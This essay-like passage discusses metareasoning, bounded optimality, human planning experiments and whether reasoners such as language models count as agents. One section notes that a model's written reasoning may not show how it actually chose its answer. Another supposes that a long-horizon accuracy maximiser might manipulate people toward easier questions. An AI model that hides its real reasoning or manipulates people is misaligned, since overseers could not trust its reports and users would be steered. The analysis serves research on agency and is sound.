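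Achilles wants the Tortoise to conclude Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, from premises A and B. The Tortoise says he does not yet accept that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise gladly accepts C, but he can still ask why he should conclude Z from A, B and C. Achilles then has to offer him D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later they are still adding premises.

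The usual response is that adding C as another statement does not help, because the Tortoise has to follow a rule to get from A and B to Z, and accepting a statement of the rule is different from following it. For example, suppose a computer file contains A and B, and no program is running. Even if C is added to the file, nothing will derive Z until a program reads the lines and acts on them. That program can be very simple, and it does not need to contain a statement that what it does is right.

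Tia's conditional belief therefore cannot work only as a hundredth premise alongside her 99 observations. It has to move her from the observations to the conclusion, which is roughly what Kearl means by saying that it initiates and sustains her thinking. Other accounts of inference are more vulnerable to the Tortoise's regress. Icard notes that John Broome and Paul Boghossian both hold that people infer a conclusion only if they see that it follows from their premises. If seeing this meant holding another belief and reasoning from it, people would always need a further belief and, like the Tortoise, would never reach the conclusion.

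Kornblith finds a similar regress in Laurence BonJour's claim that responsible believers must reflect on their beliefs. Suppose you watch the presidential motorcade drive through New York and come to believe that the President is in town. Following BonJour, you reflect on your evidence and judge that it is good. But this judgement is a new belief, which you have not reflected on. However long you continue, you will not have examined your latest belief, so no belief could meet BonJour's standard.

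Both regresses stop if a reasoner may sometimes follow a rule without first endorsing it, but the rule may still be a bad one. A reasoner that always inferred "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" would also avoid the Tortoise's problem, but it would often be wrong. Carroll's dialogue is also compatible with choosing between rules. A program can compare integration by parts with substitution before applying either, and a person can use some of her rules to find fault with another. But at some point the reasoner must apply a rule without making another choice first.

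### Choosing how to choose

Comparing two rules before applying one takes time and effort, so it would be useful to know when the comparison is worth making. Gilbert Ryle pointed out the regress this leads to in 1949, in remarks that Icard quotes. If acting intelligently required first thinking about how to act, then thinking intelligently would require first thinking about how to think, and so on.

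To illustrate this with numbers, suppose the reasoner in the earlier checking example may run only one check per problem, with the same reliability and the same deduction of 0.05. In half of its problems it starts with a credence of 0.6, and a check gains it 0.15 on average after the deduction. In the other half it starts with a credence of 0.9. Even a verdict of "false" would then leave its credence at 0.69, so a check wouldn't change its answer and the reasoner would just lose the 0.05. A reasoner that always checks gains 0.05 per problem on average. One that first calculates whether a check is worthwhile, with a deduction of 0.02 for the calculation, gains 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.055.

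Calculating first is therefore slightly better. But to discover this, the reasoner had to do another computation to compare the two policies. If 0.02 is deducted for that as well, the reasoner's gain falls to 0.035, and it would have done better to check every time without comparing the policies. It could have learned this beforehand only through a further computation, with its own deduction.

Icard's solution is a monitor that makes a simple decision: whether to think or to act. If the monitor selects thinking, the agent may ask itself anything, including how best to answer an earlier question. When the agent finishes, the monitor decides again. The monitor has to be more like a reflex than a deliberation, and its decision might depend only on the stakes and the time left. The agent can reason about its own reasoning to any depth, because the decision to stop never depends on reasoning about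 whether to stop. Icard expects agents like this to do well but leaves testing them to future work.

A reflex takes little computation because it doesn't use most of what the agent knows, but this also limits it. Icard describes a program by Lagoudakis and colleagues that looks at the length of a list and picks one of three sorting methods. The program is faster than any of the three methods alone. But if one of the methods became less reliable, the program would have no way to use that information.

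The economist Barton Lipman asked whether the regress makes it meaningless to call any way of deciding optimal. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), he considered a person's possible acts, the ways of choosing among those acts, the ways of choosing among those ways, and so on without end. He showed that, under suitable conditions, this hierarchy has a limit at which adding another level of choice changes nothing. A theorist can then treat all the levels as a single decision problem.

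Lipman's result answers the charge of incoherence. A theorist can describe the limit of the hierarchy even though no one could work through all its levels, just as a mathematician can state the sum of an infinite series without adding up every term. But a reasoner with only a few seconds to decide still has to start somewhere, and the result doesn't provide a starting point.

### Leaving the optimising to the designer

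The reasoner that paid 0.02 to compare two policies could have made the comparison once and kept the result. The better policy gains it an extra 0.005 per problem, so the comparison would pay for itself after four problems. It would do better still if somebody else made the comparison before it started work. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program is best for a given machine in a given environment. Let M be the machine, E the environment and V the expected value of what happens when the machine runs program p. The program is bounded optimal if it is

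p* = argmax V(p, M, E)

where p ranges over the programs that M can run. Any time the program spends thinking already affects V, because the world carries on while the machine computes.

In the original checking example, with no limit on checks, answering at once scored 0.60, checking once scored 0.75, and checking until one verdict led by two scored 0.794. The third program is bounded optimal for a machine that can keep count. A machine with no memory for earlier verdicts cannot run it, so checking once is the best of the three for that machine. In both cases the designer compares the programs, and the program itself does not have to calculate that it is the best one.

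Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for a simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Since exact optimality is usually too hard to achieve, they also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. This standard let them address how long to think when the deadline is unknown, a problem that seems to need metareasoning.

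Suppose that a designer can write a good program for any known deadline. If the deadline is unknown, the machine can avoid deciding how long to think by running the one-second program, then the two-second program, then the four-second program, and so on, doubling each time and keeping the latest answer. If the deadline arrives just before the fifteen-second mark, when the eight-second program would finish, the machine has the answer from the four-second program. In general, the last program to finish had more than a quarter of the available time. If longer programs give answers at least as good, a machine four times as fast would therefore do at least as well as one given the deadline in advance.

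This moves the regress to the designer, who must decide how long to spend comparing programs, but designers are no worse off than anyone else. They can stop when a program seems good enough, and they can spread the effort over every run of the program. The designer can also be a process such as natural selection or gradient descent, which can improve a program without deciding how, although neither reliably finds the best one.

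Bounded optimality also gives little help to a reasoner who is already in the middle of a problem. Icard uses the example of someone in a maze. In one sense, the best strategy available to her is to take the shortest path, which she is physically able to walk, but advising her to do so is useless because she does not know which path it is. "Try the leftmost path first and go back when you have to" is advice she can use. Icard therefore separates the use of decision theory in designing agents from its use in assessing them and in deliberating. A designer with a map can build the right turns into a robot. A critic with a map can say afterwards which turns the walker should have taken, and she may learn from this for next time, but this does not help her choose while she is still in the maze.

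The designer's map may also go out of date. If someone moves the hedges, a robot with the turns built in will walk into one. A robot that explores will be slower in the old maze but find its way through the new one. If the hedges move often enough, the bounded-optimal program may be one that searches.

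## Whether people and machines search over inference steps

The commenter who answered Demski thought that people search over inference steps for some tasks but not others. They solve a hard integral by imagining a tree of manipulations, but they find their way across a room with specialised feed-forward hardware, meaning brain circuits that carry signals from input to output without going back to try something else.

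A person's answer doesn't show whether they searched over inference steps to reach it. Suppose two students integrate 2x cos(x²) and both correctly get sin(x²). One tries integration by parts, sees that it makes the problem worse, and then tries substituting u = x². The other notices that 2x is the derivative of x² and writes down the answer without comparing any steps.

Practice seems to turn the first student into the second. In 1980, Jill Larkin, Herbert Simon and colleagues compared novices and experts on physics problems. The novices worked backwards from the quantity they had to find, looking for equations that contained it. The experts mostly worked forwards from what they knew, and were much faster. So the commenter's tree of manipulations probably describes a student better than it describes a mathematician doing routine work.

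### Turning pieces in Tetris

Researchers can test the claim about space with the video game Tetris. Pieces made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill rows. A piece falls one square every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which leaves little time for unnecessary moves.

Kirsh and Maglio (1994) wrote a Tetris program that decides where a piece should go, plans the key presses, and only then moves. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, they compared it with human players. Each press of the rotate key gives a piece a quarter turn in the same direction, so a player who worked like the program would turn a piece with four different orientations zero to three times, averaging 1.5. Real players averaged more turns than that. They often started turning a piece about half a second after it appeared, which Kirsh and Maglio thought was too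 soon for anyone to have finished planning.

Kirsh and Maglio concluded that Tetris players turn pieces partly to make thinking easier. They called this an epistemic action, a term they used only for physical actions. They estimated that turning a piece takes about 0.1 seconds, plus 0.2 seconds to select the key, while imagining the turn takes about a second.

The estimate for imagined turns comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two pieces were the same or mirror images. Their average times rose steadily with the angle between the pieces, from roughly 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. Half a turn therefore added at most 0.7 seconds, and a quarter turn about half that. The players presumably spent the remaining time looking at the pieces and pressing a button. By these estimates, turning a piece with a key press saves little time, though it may save effort because the player does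 not have to hold an image in mind.

The steady rise in response time with angle also counts against the commenter's view, since a single pass through feed-forward hardware would presumably take the same time at any angle. People seem to turn the image gradually, which isn't search either, because they compare no alternatives on the way.

Better evidence for epistemic action comes from the moment a piece enters the screen, when only one or two of its squares are visible. Kirsh and Maglio report that players were more likely to turn a piece early if neither the shape nor the column of the visible squares showed which piece it was. If the column identified the piece, they turned it no more often than when there was no ambiguity at all. Yet none of the players interviewed had noticed that different pieces start in different columns, so they had learned when a turn was informative without knowing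 it.

Players also sometimes slid a piece to the wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count columns. Intermediate players did this before long drops, which averaged 19 squares, compared with 13 for their ordinary drops. A planner that represented only the positions of the pieces could never choose this detour, because the piece ends up where it started. Kirsh and Maglio therefore proposed that a planner's states should include what the player knows, as the states of a metalevel decision process do.

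Researchers disagree about whether skilled players rely on such moves. A later paper by the same pair, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that learners undid a growing share of their moves as they improved, even while they got faster. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, studied 59 entrants in two Tetris tournaments, whose skill varied far more. Under the loosest criterion in the 2011 study, a detour was any piece that a player moved both left and right. These detours first became more common with skill and then much rarer, and the best players made hardly any. Destefano and her colleagues estimated that the players in the earlier research, even after 20 hours of practice, would have ranked near the bottom of the tournament entrants.

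Both results could be right if people use these moves while learning and later stop needing them. Berry compares a college student, who can divide 105 by 10 without scratch paper, with a nine- or ten-year-old, who might need it.

Destefano and colleagues also point out that many detours happen because a player heads for one gap, notices a better one and turns back. This is stronger evidence of search than the extra turns are, because the player has presumably compared two places for the piece. The extra turns fit a trained habit at least as well as they fit search. In Kirsh and Maglio's model, the process that directs attention can call for a turn without waiting for the process that decides where the piece should go. They describe a possible routine that recognises a piece by looking at up to three squares of its image, but needs only two looks if it can turn the piece between them. An expert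 who had learned the shorter routine could use it without comparing it with the longer one.

### Planning one click at a time

Planning is normally invisible, so Callaway and several colleagues designed a game, published in 2022, in which each step of planning requires a mouse click. Players chose a three-move route for a cartoon spider through a web. Sixteen spots on the web each hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking a spot revealed its value but forced the player to wait three seconds, which stood for the effort of thinking.

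The web had only eight routes, but players could reveal its values in more than 2.7 billion orders. The researchers calculated the best policy for choosing clicks and compared 95 people with it. People earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, but 4.94 points more than if they had clicked at random. This was about five sixths of the possible improvement over random clicking.

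In this game, the best policy mostly resembles best-first search, which continues along whichever route currently looks most promising. People's clicks matched best-first search 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicks. People were worse at knowing when to stop. The best policy stops mainly because one route is well ahead of the next best. This gap also influenced when people stopped, but less strongly, with a weight of 1.68 in a statistical model of stopping, compared with 4.64 for the best policy.

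A second experiment tested whether 298 people would change their order of clicking to suit the game. They chose among four paths of five points each. In one version, every path ended in either a gain of 20 or a loss of 40, with gains twice as likely, and every other point was a gain or loss of 1. Players could click only the next point along a path. A player who explored one path to its end before starting another would see the first ending after 5 clicks and would find a gain of 20 within 10 clicks eight times out of nine. A player who advanced along all four paths together would need 17 clicks to see an ending.

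People playing this version tended to follow one path to its end. In a version with the large values at the start of each path, they tended to check the beginnings of several paths. In a third version, where large values could be anywhere, they continued along a path if its first value was good and left the path if that value was bad. Each strategy was close to the best available for its version but much worse in the other two.

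In the third experiment, 291 people could click points in any order. When the largest values lay at the end, people were most likely to click an end point first. When all points had the same range of values, people preferred to work forwards, and 92.4% of their clicks were on points they had already traced a path to, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. This preference did them little harm, because working forwards was nearly as good as the best policy in that version.

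In seven of eight versions of the task, the best policy, with some allowance for error, predicted people's clicks better than combinations of simpler rules did. But the researchers do not know how people come so close to a policy that takes a great deal of computation to find. Planning only one click ahead takes less computation, but it generally earned less and predicted people's clicks badly. People may learn good strategies from experience. In the first three experiments, they had practice rounds, quick feedback and 25 rounds of play.

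People certainly searched over routes in these games, since they revealed the values of several and took one that looked good. It is less clear that they searched over clicks. One player might compare possible clicks by what they are likely to achieve, thinking "if I check the end of this path, I may not need to check the others". Another might start at the end out of habit, and both would produce the same data.

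Clicking also removes the need to remember values, which is part of ordinary planning, because the revealed values stay on the screen. People may take more shortcuts when they plan in their heads. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* cites research by Huys and colleagues showing that people often stop considering a line of action once they find a large loss in it, and that they store and reuse sequences of actions.

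Felso argues in a dissertation that seemingly poor planning may be the best choice for someone who finds it hard to look far ahead. That is plausible, but an analyst who can adjust how hard planning is assumed to be for each person can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. The explanation is much stronger if the difficulty estimated from one task also predicts what the same person does in another.

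People can also use the results of somebody else's search instead of repeating it. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences that other people discovered, and recognise when to use each.

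### Integration with and without steps

The commenter's example is easier to study in machines. James Slagle's integration program, SAINT (1961), searched. When its safe transformations did not finish a problem, it generated several others that might help, each leading to a new integral. It then worked on the integral that looked simplest, judging by how deeply its functions were nested. SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's first-year calculus exams, taking an average of two minutes each. Slagle nevertheless concluded that recognising patterns was fundamentally important, presumably because a program that recognises which transformation fits has fewer to try.

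In 2019, Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a transformer to integrate functions without writing any intermediate steps. One of their methods was to generate random functions and differentiate them, which is easy for a computer. They then trained the network to write the original function when given its derivative.

The network writes an answer one symbol at a time. When it always took the most likely symbol, it solved 98.4% of new integrals produced in this way. With beam search, which keeps several partial answers and repeatedly discards the least likely, it solved 99.7%. The network kept 50 answers, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. On second-order differential equations, which are harder, beam search raised the score from 43% to 81%.

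Beam search compares alternatives, but it scores them by the probability the network assigns to each string of symbols. The network had learned to produce integrals without searching over the steps a student would take, such as integrating by parts or changing a variable. Unlike SAINT, which could only fail to find an answer, the network could give a wrong one. In 2021, Sean Welleck and colleagues found many simple variations on solvable problems that a network of this type got wrong, which suggests that its learned procedure works best on problems similar to those it was trained on.

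### Searching for proofs

Some programs that prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, search over inference steps, and others do not. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, does. Its neural network generates possible next steps and scores how promising the resulting positions are, and a tree search uses this output to decide what to explore. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but took up to three days to do so.

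DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) instead writes a whole proof, after some informal reasoning, and submits it to the checker. On a standard set of competition problems, its largest version solved about 62% with one attempt per problem and 89% with 8,192 attempts. Generating thousands of proofs and keeping one that passes is a search over complete proofs, but the model gets no feedback from the checker on which unfinished proof to continue.

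The success of whole-proof models shows that a prover can do well without an outside program comparing its steps. It doesn't show that step-by-step search is useless, because whole-proof models and step-by-step provers also differ in size and training. The two approaches also overlap in AlphaProof, which trained on the results of its searches and used that training to guide later ones. For its hardest Olympiad problems, it generated variations of the problem and trained on them before returning to the original.

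In *Learning to search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) had already built a search algorithm that learns how to carry out its own steps, including which position to look at next and how to use the result. This blurs the distinction between search and a fixed procedure, because the program compares possible actions but may choose where to look by a fixed routine it has learned.

### Charging a language model for its reasoning

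In principle, one could give a language model a metalevel decision process and have it calculate the value of every step before taking it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did something simpler. They rewarded written reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalised it for its length. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and z the reasoning. The reward is

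R = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ · length(z)

where the length is in tokens (words or parts of words) and γ sets the penalty for each token.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A passage of 100 tokens raises this to 0.8, and one of 60 tokens raises it to 0.7. If γ is 0.01, the shorter passage scores higher, with ln 3.5 − 0.6 = 0.65 compared to ln 4 − 1 = 0.39 for the longer one. On an easy question, where reasoning could only raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, even six tokens of reasoning would score lower than none.

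The researchers sampled four passages of reasoning for each training question, kept those that scored above average for that question, and trained the model to imitate them. They did this five times, with questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an older method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the correct answer, whatever its length.

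| Model | Training method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | STaR | 47.4 | 222.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Reward with length penalty | 50.1 | 170.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | STaR | 61.9 | 215.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Reward with length penalty | 63.5 | 146.2 |

The new method shortened the output by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. The gains in accuracy are less certain because the 95% intervals overlap. The models wrote much less on questions that a model could answer without reasoning, and the difference in length between easy and hard questions was larger than with STaR.

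The trained models do not calculate the value of a computation. The reward depends on the correct answer, which is available only in training, and the comparison between four passages also happens only then. In the tests, each model wrote a single passage, always choosing the most likely next token. It had learned how long to think about different kinds of question, much as Icard's five-case agent looked up how many samples to draw. The optimising clearly happened in training, though a single passage of reasoning could still contain a search.

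### Models that write down their search

Developers train newer reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long passages before answering. In these passages, the models often do seem to search, producing options, testing them and keeping the best one. For example, a model asked to make 29 from 3, 7 and 50 might write that 50 − 7 is 43 and that 3 will not turn 43 into 29, then go back and find that 50 − 3 × 7 works.

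Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used puzzles like this to compare two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. After the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and the Llama model about 30%. The Qwen model already tended to check its work and backtrack before this training. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on examples of this behaviour, it improved about as much as the Qwen model, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. The models needed the habit of searching before reinforcement learning could improve them much.

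Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new ways to reason. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to write, on the first attempt, solutions they could already find by repeated sampling. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts.

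A model's written search may also not be how it chose its answer. It can list two methods after it has already settled on one internally, as happened when hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Conversely, a network that writes nothing may still look ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess program Leela, which can choose a strong move in a single pass without tree search. In a set of chess puzzles, a simple probe of the network's internal activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares involved in that later move made the network much worse at choosing its current move.

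So a feed-forward network can represent future steps, and the commenter overstates the contrast between tree search and a single pass. But the network may follow one promising line instead of comparing several. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training is less likely to produce search over candidates than people often assume. A short program that searches may take many steps, whereas a trained network has a fixed amount of computation per pass and little pressure to keep its program short. The chess result is compatible with this argument because it is evidence of looking ahead but not of comparing candidates.

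### Telling a search from a habit

In one test, animal psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for sugar and then, away from the lever, make it ill after it eats sugar. A moderately trained rat presses less as soon as it returns to the lever, even if no sugar comes out, while a rat with very long training tends to carry on pressing. Only the moderately trained rat's behaviour seems to depend on the sugar's current value. The test works because the experimenter changes the sugar's value without letting the rat practise under the new conditions.

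None of the planning experiments does quite this. Each person in the second and third experiments played only one version of the game, after being told how it worked and practising it, so habit could explain why they clicked in a suitable order. In a stronger test, researchers would tell people halfway through that the large values had moved from the ends of the paths to the beginnings, and then look at their next click.

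The fourth experiment comes closest to such a test. In it, 93 people planned road trips and typed the names of cities to see hotel prices. In 7.2% of cases they looked up a city before any city leading to it, and they did this more often when skipping ahead was more useful. Its usefulness depended on the map and the prices they had already seen, and each person planned only eight trips. A fixed order of steps can't explain this pattern, but a rule of thumb that responds to the map still could.

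Programs such as SAINT and AlphaProof don't need a behavioural test, because their designers can list the steps the programs considered and rejected. The test would be more informative for language models. The models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained have the penalty for each token built into their weights, and the questions don't state it. If the penalty became ten times as large, the models would write as much as before until somebody retrained them. Researchers could instead train a model with many different penalties, state the current one in each question, and then try a penalty outside the training range. A model that shortened its reasoning appropriately would at least have learned how the value of a step depends on the penalty. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it had compared one step with another.

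## What it costs to call a reasoner an agent

People often say that a language model is trying to get the right answer, and thinking of it this way usually helps them predict what it will write. The phrase matters even if one has to look inside the model to find out whether it compares alternatives, because describing a reasoner as an agent that maximises accuracy causes three problems. The description needs extra parts, it predicts behaviour that the reasoner may not show, and it encourages worries and hopes that make sense only for agents.

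To say that a reasoner conditionalises, we have to specify its starting credences and the rule. To say that it maximises accuracy, we also have to specify what it chooses among (credences, inference steps or outward actions), how it measures accuracy, how far ahead it looks and how it compares its options. An accuracy maximiser still needs the rule, because the searcher in the coin example could not score any credence until it had the calculator's answer.

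What we should expect from an accuracy maximiser depends heavily on the time horizon. A reasoner that wanted to be as accurate as possible over a year would try to arrange for easier questions, much as a pupil who cared only about her average mark would choose easy subjects. Myopic training tends to remove this behaviour from a predictor. Someone who calls the predictor an accuracy maximiser without saying over what period may therefore expect it to manipulate people when it has no tendency to.

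Demski was uncomfortable at finding two consequentialist agents in one system only because he counted the predictor as an agent, a description he later withdrew. Such a description can also raise hopes, since someone who believes that a model wants to be right may expect it to notice what it doesn't know and find out. Knowing that a model follows a rule for updating on evidence gives no reason to expect this, because the rule applies only once the evidence has arrived.

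### Accurate beliefs first, actions second

In a separate forum discussion about whether people should let the consequences of a belief influence whether they hold it, one participant defended a two-step theory. A reasoner first forms accurate models of the world, then uses them to choose the action with the best consequences. The participant considered this simpler than the rival theory, which was to do whatever has the best consequences, including the consequences of one's own thinking.

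The rival theory is shorter to state because it has one principle instead of two. But anyone who follows it has to predict what their own thinking will cause, which requires accurate beliefs. They therefore need everything the two-step theory requires, plus a model of themselves.

The participant drew on the idea of a decision-determined problem, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's manuscript on timeless decision theory. In such a problem, the payoff depends on what an agent decides but not on the algorithm it used to decide. For example, the problem is decision-determined if a powerful being offers you several boxes and pays you based only on which one you take. It would no longer be decision-determined if the being fined people who took a box because its name came first in the alphabet, but not people who took the same box for another reason. The participant thought that having to allow for the side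 effects of one's way of thinking was like facing such a fine, and that it was reasonable to concentrate on problems without one.

This restriction excludes some ordinary problems. Anyone with a deadline is worse off using a slow algorithm than a fast one, even if both lead to the same decision. In Leap, Bob's chance of crossing the chasm depends on his confidence as well as on his decision to jump. The participant conceded that the two-step theory can't be the complete truth about intelligence, because a thinker's beliefs are part of the world.

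The same participant also argued that if several people draw a map together and each may distort it for private benefit, the map will end up full of errors. They can all agree on accuracy, because an accurate map is useful to everyone. Another participant replied that this explains why such appeals to consequences seldom persuade others, but gives no reason to ignore them when everyone's interests coincide. The reply seems right, though people who try to judge case by case whether a distortion would benefit everyone may often judge in their own favour.

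### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested deciding whether to call something an agent by how well that description predicts its behavior. One can predict a system's behavior from the laws of physics or from what its designer built it to do. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program can predict that it will save its queen without knowing anything about its code.

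Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way. He accepted that this makes agency depend partly on the observer. Martians clever enough to predict people particle by particle would not need to attribute beliefs to us. But he thought the patterns that make the stance work exist whether or not anybody uses them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws already predict that a falling stone travels in a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is strong for a computer that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's policy network plays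 well even without tree search, and its goal is simply to win, while a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights.

The Go example shows that the stance can be useful for a system that does not search, and the same is true of predictors. For a network with billions of weights, "it will give the most accurate answer it can" may be the only description short enough to use. For the small sequence predictor with three hypotheses, saying that it wants to be accurate adds no predictions, because a few lines of arithmetic already give every output.

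*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests that if describing an AI system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that the system is one. The paper contrasts this with the view that such systems' algorithms leave no room for real agency. The evidence is presumably weaker when there is an equally good description that mentions no agent, as with the small predictor.

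Some critics find the stance too permissive. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves exactly as if its goal were to set that temperature, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They argue that before calling anything an agent, we must first settle where its boundary lies, what would make it the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting, and that each of these choices is arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops the stance mathematically, likewise treats it as optional and notes that one can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways.

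Another objection, raised in an online discussion of Dennett, is that the intentional stance cannot by itself support warnings about dangerous AI. People who give such warnings predict that a system will do something new and harmful because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that people have predicted the system successfully by assuming one, it is unclear why the predictions should hold in situations nobody has observed. Someone replied that one could also require the description to work in new situations, but accepted that this would need further assumptions about how the system works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on such predictions, which apply even if the system has a model of the world that guides its behaviour.

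### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation. They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which usually does what is best for some goal. They start by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as the system acts.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device based each move on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 24 combinations and about 280 trillion different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured the device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured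 the agent by about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

A more complicated description can easily justify its added complexity if it explains the behaviour much better. In one trajectory, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explained this better than an agent with a single fixed goal, by about a trillion to one. When agents were allowed to change goals occasionally, with a small penalty for doing so, the agent explained it better than the device by several hundred trillion to one.

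But the result depends on what the researchers count as complexity. They let the agent plan its route without counting the planning method in the length of its description. In their more general theory, a device whose description is n bits long receives a weight of 2^-n. Because one possible device is a program that contains a goal and a planning method, the evidence can never favour the agent by more bits than it takes to write down the planning method. Orseau and colleagues mention another weighting that also penalises long computations. Almost anything might look like an agent under that weighting, so they suggest giving agents a lower weight.

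When we describe a falling stone or a moving triangle as an agent, it may be reasonable to leave out how it plans, because the aim is only to predict what it will do. Someone who wants to know whether a reasoner searches over its beliefs should include the search method in the description, because whether the reasoner has one is the question.

### Repaying ten bits

Suppose we have a complete description of a reasoner as a fixed procedure and want to redescribe it as an accuracy maximiser. We have to pick one of four sets of options, one of four measures of accuracy, one of eight time horizons and one of eight search methods. That gives 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 combinations, so specifying one takes ten bits, or ten answers to yes-or-no questions. If the combinations are equally likely and nothing else favours either description, the prior odds of any particular maximiser against the fixed procedure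 are 1 to 1,024.

On most questions, both descriptions predict the same credence, so even a million reports of the predicted credence would leave the odds at 1 to 1,024. The fact that a reasoner's beliefs are always as accurate as its evidence allows is therefore no reason to prefer "it maximises accuracy" to "it conditionalises".

To change the odds, we need cases where the two descriptions predict different choices. Suppose the reasoner can choose whether its next question is easy or hard. The maximiser always chooses the easy one if it looks far enough ahead. The description of the fixed procedure doesn't include difficulty, so we assign each choice a probability of 1/2. Each easy choice is then one bit of evidence for the maximiser, doubling its odds. After ten easy choices in a row the odds are even, and after twenty they are 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

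A single hard choice would refute the hypothesis that the reasoner is a maximiser that never makes mistakes. If we allow the maximiser to choose wrongly 10% of the time, each easy choice multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and it takes twelve in a row to raise them above even. Each hard choice divides the odds by five, which cancels almost three easy ones.

A defender of the agentive description could avoid the ten bits by claiming that the reasoner is some kind of accuracy maximiser, without saying which. This claim can start with even odds, but its predictions are weaker. Some of the 1,024 versions consider only the present question, so they have no reason to prefer an easy question next time. If half the versions are like this, the claim gives an easy choice a probability of 0.75, and the first easy choice multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.

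The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the reasoner has a habit of choosing short questions, which happen to be easy. Adding this habit to the fixed procedure might take only two or three bits, and the result would predict all the easy choices as well as the maximiser does. To tell the two apart, we would have to make the short questions hard and see whether the reasoner still chooses them.

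### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that the comparison of agents with devices considers only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe might therefore count as an agent that wants to stop the water, even though it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

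Their example of something that does adapt is a mouse on icy ground between two squares. The mouse reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and slips to the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of cheese, and heading left gives it 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, these chances swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts heading left is an agent by this definition.

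An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, while the resulting policy generally is not, because it stays fixed after training.

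This helps to explain why Demski and his commenter described the same predictor so differently. Demski was thinking about how a system learns to predict, and the commenter was thinking about a program that predicts by following a plan already in place. If engineers changed the penalty, a finished predictor would give the same answers as before, but training would produce a different predictor. But training is myopic, so it adapts only to some effects. If the predictor and its training together count as an agent, the agent's goal is a low penalty on each question separately, not accuracy overall.

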